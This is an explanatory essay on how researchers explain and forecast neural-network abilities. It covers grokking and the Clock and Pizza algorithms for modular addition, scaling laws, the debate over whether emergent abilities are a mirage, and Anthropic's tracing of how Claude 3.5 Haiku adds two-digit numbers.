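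When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs, its loss rose sharply, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, apparently because the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten signals that the last step takes from the middle units, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

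Any of these tests could have shown the explanation to be wrong. The strictest replaced the network's scores with the formula's, fitting only the weight of each frequency to the data. The loss on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The explanation still isn't perfect, since the formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores and 79 of the middle units fit the pattern less well. Four more networks that started from different random parameters used the same method, but with different sets of three or four frequencies.

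### What changed before the jump

Interpretability researchers call a part of a network that carries out a recognisable procedure a circuit. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could go back through saved copies of the network and watch it form. They used two progress measures, numbers that change gradually while the visible performance stays flat:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the outputs. It shows how good the new circuit is on its own.
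- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are missing. It shows how well the network can do without the new circuit.

For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary scores barely changed, but excluded loss rose because the network relied increasingly on the circuit, even for pairs it had memorised. Restricted loss also began to fall. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000 the network lost its memorised answers and finally began to solve new pairs. The finished circuit needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favoured it.

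The apparently sudden ability had therefore been forming for about 8,000 passes, while leftover memorisation masked it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives even stronger evidence that the method can be present before it works. Some networks in its experiments were trained on many deliberately wrong answers and got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. Idealised networks built from the wave patterns in those networks' parameters got 95.8 per cent right.

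In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking never happened without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. This seems to conflict with the million-step run, which had no such pressure. They suggest that occasional instabilities in training may have a similar effect in such runs.

It is less obvious how gradual changes can build a circuit whose parts help little on their own. Nanda and colleagues discuss the induction circuit, which helps language models continue a sequence that has appeared before. One part marks each word with the word that came before it, and another uses those marks to find what followed the current word last time. The researchers suspect that a random network already contains faint versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. As one part of a circuit improves, the others become more useful, so the circuit grows faster.

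*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this idea for simplified two-layer networks. Each unit starts with several frequencies. The one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned with the unit's output grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate. This helps explain why networks with different random starts end up with different frequencies.

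### Different algorithms for the same sums

A small change to the network can change the method it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Standard transformers used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention weights so that the weights no longer depended on the inputs, the network could not multiply in the same way and used another method, called the Pizza.

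The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point midway between them. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4 o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie toward 2 o'clock and the midpoint of the third lies toward 8 o'clock, so all three are on the line from 2 to 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which its units can easily calculate because |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

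The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, the centre of the clock, although their sums differ. The Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w_k(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero for such pairs. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

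Both networks got every answer right, so no test of their answers could have distinguished them. Zhong and colleagues also found other methods. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles, and for those with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The cutoff for counting an arrangement as a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have used imperfect circles, but some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left these networks to be analysed later.

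*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. One group of numbers below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, another leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, and only 10 is in both groups. Unlike 91, which is 7 × 13, a prime such as 113 does not split into smaller factors. But each frequency still favours a group of answers, and the correct answer is the number that all the groups share. In the earlier example of the network, frequency 14 favours 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, while frequency 35 favours 59, 17 and 88, so both groups include 17.

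This theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in networks of both kinds. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two seems to depend on what the explanation is for. They can be treated as one when predicting how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which sums it is most likely to get wrong requires distinguishing them.

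### Predicting when a network will grok

Nanda and colleagues could calculate their progress measures only after identifying the frequencies that the finished network used. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. This can show that an ability was forming, but it doesn't give advance warning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

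Several papers from 2026 do offer forecasts. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) follows the sum of the squares of all the parameters, which shrinks exponentially after the network has memorised its examples. The jump comes when this sum reaches a threshold V*. If the sum is V_mem at memorisation and shrinks at a rate of 2κηλ, where η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay and κ is a fitted constant, the wait is

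ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

Doubling the weight decay should therefore roughly halve the delay. The researchers fitted the constants on one setting, then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, but the average error was 17.7 per cent, about as much as repeated runs of the same setting differ from each other.

Other forecasts are rougher. The method in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes its prediction of the delay at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of 34.6 per cent. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) measures how evenly the network's internal activity is spread, which gives about 12,000 steps of useful warning. But around 45 per cent of the variation in its data comes from differences between random starts.

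None of these forecasts requires knowing how the network adds. A network that used the Clock and one that used the Pizza would have the same sum of squared parameters if their parameters were equally large. Engineers could therefore predict when an ability will appear without being able to explain it.

### From unexplained to explained

Nobody wrote the rotation method into these networks, and in January 2022 nobody could say how they worked. Power and colleagues had noticed that one network arranged the numbers in a ring, but they did not work out what it did with the ring. A year later the method was in print, with tests. If the ability was deeply emergent in 2022, it had stopped being so by 2023. (One could object that in 2022 hardly anyone had made a serious attempt to explain it.)

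Unlike Thompson and Layzell, the researchers had every number they needed from the start, but they lacked a way to describe those numbers. The table of parameters looks like noise, but it becomes a short list of frequencies when rewritten as waves.

The explanation also improved gradually. He and colleagues argue that even after 2023 nobody had fully explained how the units' noisy signals combine into a reliable answer. In their networks, units with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel out as in a majority vote. They also divide grokking into three stages. The network first memorises, and in the next two stages weight decay removes noise and refines the frequencies.

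### How much this suggests about large models

The case shows that training can produce a method that people can understand and test, even when nobody designed it. This network does not fit Wolfram's view that trained networks typically cannot be explained by such a method. The method also appears outside transformers that add symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

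But this task was unusually easy to study. The researchers could check all 12,769 possible inputs, which is impossible for a language model. They also recognised the network's method, because mathematicians had known the trigonometric identities it uses for centuries. There is no comparable theory of how to summarise a report or judge whether a joke is funny, so researchers might find the right parts of a network and not recognise what they do.

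Size is another obstacle. GPT-3 has over 700,000 times as many parameters as the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and their analysis took a lot of manual work on one behaviour. The results of Zhong and colleagues also show that an explanation of one network may not hold for another with a slightly different design. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking for images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and required a slightly unusual set-up.

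Nanda and colleagues were unsure whether their approach would scale to large models, or even whether all the sophisticated behaviour of such models has an explanation that people could understand. They thought it relatively plausible that researchers would fully explain only small models, and use what they learned to recognise fragments of the same mechanisms in large ones.

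## Abilities that appear as language models grow

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers testing larger and larger language models noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Small models failed a task, models ten times their size failed it too, and then a still larger one could do it. Hardly anyone knew what had changed inside the models, so researchers studied the abilities by plotting test scores against model size.

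*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concludes that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the ability, so an ability can be emergent in this sense without being deeply emergent, and vice versa.

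GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers until the computation used to train them reached about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for three-digit addition alone: models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion model got 80 per cent.

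Another curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. For example, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

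Even a model's developers can misjudge why it fails at a task. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

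The size at which an ability appears varies between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, had scored near chance, though both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

### Why the overall loss is predictable

The same models improved very steadily at predicting text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that connects a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computation it used. In a simple version,

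loss = (*c* / *N*)^*a*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *a* are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives log(loss) = *a* log *c* − *a* log *N*, which is a straight line. Engineers can therefore train several small models, draw the line through their losses and extend it to a model they haven't built yet.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated *a* at about 0.076 and *c* at about 8.8 × 10¹³ for models with plenty of training data. With these values, increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The formula gives losses of about 2.33, 1.95 and 1.64 for models with 1.3, 13 and 130 billion parameters. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 10, 14 and 19 per cent for the actual next token. The loss can't keep falling towards zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, so later formulas add a constant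 for the loss that remains.

The formula doesn't describe grammar, arithmetic or any part of the network, so engineers can use it without knowing how a model predicts a single word. According to Ganguli and colleagues, such scaling laws also reduce the risk of investing in large models, because a company can calculate what loss a model will reach on a given budget.

Developers can calculate in advance how well a language model will perform on average, but not what it will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so the score on one task can change quickly while the average changes slowly. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model often consistently fails at a task that another model, trained the same way at five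 or ten times the scale, does well. People can overlook an ability even in a finished model. Researchers didn't discover that GPT-3 could reason step by step until several months after the public had started using it.

### How harsh scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns a point only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability *p*⁵.

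| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but the share of perfect answers rises from nearly zero to more than half. A short test exaggerates this contrast. With *p* at 0.2, a model answers about one question in 3,000 perfectly, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

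The same reasoning makes GPT-3's addition curve look much less abrupt. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean that the models got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of single digits right. (This is only a rough guide, because some answers have four digits and errors are not really independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say openly that the independence assumption is false.)

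"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When only perfect answers counted but the test had many more questions, even the small models did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly exponentially with answer length, as expected when every token must be right.

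Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under two scores. One gives a point only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Under the second score, a model that raises its probability for the right option from 0.2 to 0.3 still gets no point if it gives another option 0.4. When they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer, LaMDA's jumps on these tasks disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, for example by giving a point only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

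In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric". But the paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scores

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already checked three tasks using scores that give partial credit, and performance still jumped on all three. But Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing in simulations that two of the scores, BLEU and ROUGE, also react sharply to small changes in the error rate.

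*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides better evidence. It measures performance on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. All three start to improve only once the model's overall loss has fallen below a certain value, so using a continuous score doesn't remove the turning point.

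A model's loss can also improve smoothly without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answer fell steadily even in models that were only guessing. But the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities to all the options. The losses on right and wrong answers diverged only at a larger size, when accuracy also rose.

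Getting the whole answer right also matters in practice. If one digit of an account number is wrong, the payment doesn't reach the right person. A model that gets 59 per cent of answers entirely right is useful in ways that one at 3 per cent is not, even if its accuracy per token rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want. Their formula can help forecast when a model will reach a useful level, but the change in usefulness is still real.

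A smooth performance curve doesn't explain an ability. Even if GPT-3's accuracy on individual digits rose gradually, researchers still had to find out how the model computed each digit.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most of these curves have only one model at each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

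At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers well and others hardly at all, with few in between. Anyone who trained one model per size could therefore get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the chance of success and the average score of successful runs changed gradually. Suppose, for example, that a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90 per cent. If 40 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the average score rises from 36 to 54 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent.

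The researchers still found two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so harsh scoring did not create the groups. They also found a real threshold, because successful runs appeared suddenly when the models had three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads, which are attention mechanisms that work side by side. But successful runs were the majority only in larger models, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the size the task requires.

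Training a large model hundreds of times was not practical, so for MMLU the team started with Qwen2.5, an existing model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most of the models scored near zero because they did not give answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, they split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25 per cent or more. With over 20 per cent, they all scored at roughly the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10 per cent exam questions.

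This experiment is mainly about learning a format, and the models shared most of their parameters, so it may understate or overstate the differences between fully separate runs. It still suggests that part of the jump on MMLU came from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, not from a sudden gain in knowledge of law or history.

### Sudden steps behind a smooth average

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a smooth fall in loss could be the sum of many sudden steps. In their model, predicting text requires many separate skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and larger networks can hold more skills.

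Suppose networks learn the most commonly needed skills first, and the *k*-th most common skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to 1/*k*². A network with the first 10 skills makes errors in about 6 per cent of cases because it lacks the skill needed, and one with the first 100 makes errors in about 0.6 per cent. More generally, if the share is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), the error rate after learning *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*a*, which is a power law like the one for loss.

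One theory of how networks learn language assumes that language divides into separate skills, which networks learn in order of frequency. Under this theory, a task that needs five skills will seem to become possible when the network learns the last of them, even though the overall loss hardly changes at that moment. The theory's formula for the loss works whatever the skills are, which would explain why researchers can predict the loss so well while knowing so little about what the network has learned. However, nobody has shown that the theory's assumption is generally true.

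In some tasks, partial knowledge doesn't improve the score. In the sparse parity task, a network is given a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether certain positions, for example three of them, contain an odd number of ones. It isn't told which positions count. Even if it finds two of them, its answer is no better than chance, because the third is as likely to be 0 as 1. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that networks make hidden progress on this task before their scores improve, as they do in grokking.

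*From Approximation to Emergence* classes sparse parity and Michaud's separate skills as solvable models of emergence, meaning they are simple enough for researchers to derive the learning curve mathematically instead of only measuring it. These models prove that sudden learning and smooth scaling can coexist, but not that they did in GPT-3.

### Forecasting single abilities

An ability can't always be forecast by plotting small models' scores on a task and extending the curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that this method fails when the curve has a break, because the formula that fits the scores before the break doesn't apply after it. Some scores get worse as models grow, or get worse and then recover. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. A well-chosen scoring method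 removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

Many researchers therefore forecast the loss first and use it to forecast the ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* supports this with evidence that models with equal perplexity have the same abilities, including ones that are hard to predict. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.95 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost identical losses differed substantially on particular tasks. Perhaps models with equal loss have the same abilities only if they were trained in similar ways.

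Other methods make less precise predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* runs each model once over expert solutions and uses the results to predict which models will do better on new tasks. This ranks the models but doesn't predict the size at which an ability will appear. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that models with a given amount of computation are likely to reach. It doesn't try to predict each model's score, because later stages of training often bring out hidden abilities and make otherwise similar models very different.

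Some tests are better suited to forecasting than others. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares how well a test separates good models from bad ones with how much its scores vary by chance, and uses the ratio to judge whether small models' results will be a useful guide to larger models' results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to forecast scores without assuming they follow a particular formula, and describes reliable prediction of individual tasks as a continuing challenge.

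All these methods use sizes, losses and scores, so even a perfect forecast would not explain how the model does the task. Under Michaud's model, knowing more about mechanisms might improve forecasts, because someone who knew which skills a task needs could check which ones a language model lacks. But researchers would first have to identify the skills.

### A test that looks inside the network

The 2022 definition of emergence sets no conditions on what happens inside a model. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a new skill should be called emergent only if the network has also reorganised itself in a way that permits a shorter description. A few variables must be enough to predict what the network does, as in the fluid description of air.

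They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- Adding components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes abruptly, as when water freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
- The network forms compressed representations and uses them to work better.
- It discovers a small set of basic elements, a kind of alphabet, from which it can build everything else.
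- It can use what it learned from one task to do different ones.

A jump in a test score is not enough to show emergence, because the score doesn't measure whether the network has reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may fail completely until someone adds its last line, and nobody would call the finished program emergent for that reason. They also doubt that comparing such jumps to freezing is apt, because temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model includes billions of parameters and a huge collection of human writing.

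*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses such doubts. It reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same moment in training, and concludes that the model has genuinely reorganised. This makes a scoring error less likely, but word length and vocabulary describe the text the model produces. They don't provide the shorter description of the model's workings that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

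OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a better candidate. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence through compression, although it involved no increase in size. They also mention a later study claiming that the network relied on a large "bag of heuristics", or narrow rules. They think the evidence that the representation caused the network's moves was weak.

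The small network that learned modular addition seems to pass their test more clearly, because a few frequencies and some trigonometry describe most of what it does. If Wolfram is right that his messy rule arrays have no shorter description, they would fail the test even if they were useful.

Under this test, researchers also can't confirm that an ability is emergent until they have explained at least part of it. A deeply emergent ability may well have a short description that nobody has found yet. Until somebody finds it, researchers can't tell whether Krakauer and colleagues would count the ability as emergent.

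### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. For example, a quartz crystal generates a voltage when squeezed. The voltage is a collective effect of the crystal's silicon and oxygen atoms, which nobody designed or trained to produce it.

In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes largely from outside the system. Brains, economies and language models absorb facts and rules from surroundings that are already complex, and learning adjusts their parts individually. If a model can add, it may be because its training text contained many sums. The more knowledge language contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on language acquires some of it.

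Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence in such cases about what the parts do, what the whole does, and how the one leads to the other. They still accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence, and give flocks of birds as an example.

Krakauer and colleagues also say that people would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This seems too strong for language models, whose training text contains correct sums but not the method for doing them. Their own test allows trained abilities to count as emergent, because it depends on what forms inside the network rather than on where the examples came from.

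They are more doubtful about intelligence than about particular abilities. A calculator can do a lot of arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for finding compact ideas that are easy to adapt to many problems, which they summarise as "less is more". They consider it unproven in language models. Emergent intelligence in this sense concerns what the system understands rather than what its makers understand.

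### Are the abilities "genuinely" emergent?

The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the dispute about scores misses the point. He argues that neural networks are complex dynamical systems, like those in physics, chemistry and biology. In his view, their abilities are genuinely emergent because they come from simple units working together and do not reduce to what each unit does alone. He calls the result "creation without understanding", though he admits the phrase exaggerates, since people build these networks deliberately and understand a single artificial neuron very well.

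He argues partly that abilities belong to the whole network. When a network recognises cats, that ability is indeed spread across its parameters, and no single unit or layer has it. But an airliner's ability to fly also belongs to the whole aircraft, and engineers can explain it.

Havlík also relies on a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result of training as much as choosing new values for all of them. He compares this to the chaotic behaviour of the weather. Such sensitivity is good evidence that nobody can predict exactly which network training will produce but, as with the double pendulum, it doesn't show that nobody can explain the result.

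Havlík's strongest claim is that no one can analytically derive a network's large-scale behaviour from the activity of its neurons. The modular addition network is a counterexample. It is nonlinear and started from random values, yet researchers derived its answers from what its parts do. Larger networks may be different, but nonlinearity and random starting values can't be the reason, because the small network has both. His narrower claim, that such a derivation is practically impossible for today's large models, is more defensible. It describes the current state of research, which might change.

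Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that test scores can't settle whether an ability is emergent and that researchers need to study what happens inside a network. Meanwhile, he infers emergence from the kind of system a network is, while Krakauer and colleagues want to see the new organisation first. Their position is safer because it requires evidence about the particular ability and doesn't treat a missing explanation as a discovery.

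### A steady index and a sudden leap

In 2026, average scores still rise smoothly, while results on single tests can change abruptly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, its Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, as Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*. Since late 2024, the best score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year.

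ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best leading model scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

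At 14 points a year, the index would rise about 7 points in the six months between the first and last of these results. A forecast of the index made by extending the line would have been roughly right, but the line could not have been used to predict that ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise from almost zero to more than half.

These figures come from different models and companies, whose training differed in more than scale, so they do not show that one growing model suddenly acquired an ability. The score also depends on the harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used methods OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. Harsh scoring could also explain part of the jump, as in the earlier cases.

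Engineers can forecast a model's loss from a formula that doesn't describe how the model works. Understanding how a model works also doesn't guarantee that researchers can predict when it will learn a task. Researchers explained how a small network does modular addition but couldn't predict when its test scores would jump. In sparse parity, the correct method is known from the start, but it is not obvious when a particular network will learn it.

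Even a perfectly smooth, predictable curve for GPT-3's accuracy at addition as models grew would not have shown how the model carries a digit. Researchers had to trace the calculation inside a language model to learn how it does this.

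## How a large language model adds two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how it does this for 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports this case and several others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and analyses the addition in more detail.

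According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits. It has not memorised the answers to all sums of two numbers, nor does it use the method that children learn at school, though these were the two obvious guesses.

### Features and attribution graphs

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. Looking at the units one by one therefore reveals little.

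Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate Haiku's units:

1. At each layer, the transcoder reads the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and calculates many weighted sums of them. A sum that exceeds a threshold becomes the strength of one feature. The others count as zero.
2. It combines the active features to reconstruct what Haiku's own units produce at that layer and the later ones.
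3. Training reduces the quantity (error in the copy) + λ × (penalty for active features), where λ sets how much the penalty matters.

The penalty makes the transcoder use only a few features at each token, so that people can inspect them. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

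Putting the transcoder in place of Haiku's units gives a replacement model, which does roughly the same job with parts that are easier to interpret. In a test that left out the easiest tokens, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. When researchers study one prompt, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. They also reuse the original model's attention weights without explaining them.

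An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features affect one another on that prompt. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

a_s × w_st,

where a_s is how active *s* is and w_st is the weight that connects it to *t*. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can see what switched it on. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the parts that have little effect on the answer, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

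### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

Addition is unusually easy to study in this way. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated each feature. In a table of all the sums, those that activate a feature for totals around 92, for example, form a diagonal band.

For 36 + 59, one path through the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for totals near 92.

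Another path computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Both paths raise the model's score for 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would be enough to choose 95 over 85 and 105. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1, because the estimate already covers the tens. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of medium precision, which helps join the other two.

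The model needs lookup features because, as Ameisen and colleagues show, a single feature can't go directly from the two numbers to their total. Suppose a feature adds a score g(*a*) for the first number to a score h(*b*) for the second, and is active when the result is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both positive. The same four scores make up g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4), so at least one of those must be positive too. A feature meant to detect a total of 5 would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Lookup features avoid this problem because each one only has to recognise a particular combination.

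Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the calculation differently. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that represents size. The models add using a version of the Clock, the rotation method found in the small network that learned modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, since a circle can determine the last digit while the line gives the estimate. But Haiku also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and these don't fit the helix.

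### Interfering with the sum

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check whether Haiku works the same way. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time inside Haiku and observed what changed.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 also weakened the lookup feature and the features for the last digit of the total, but the estimate of 92 changed little. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not affect the path for the last digit.

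These results support the claim that there are separate paths, but they don't show that the researchers can predict the damaged model's exact answers. The 8 suggests that the model added the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take this kind of pattern too seriously.

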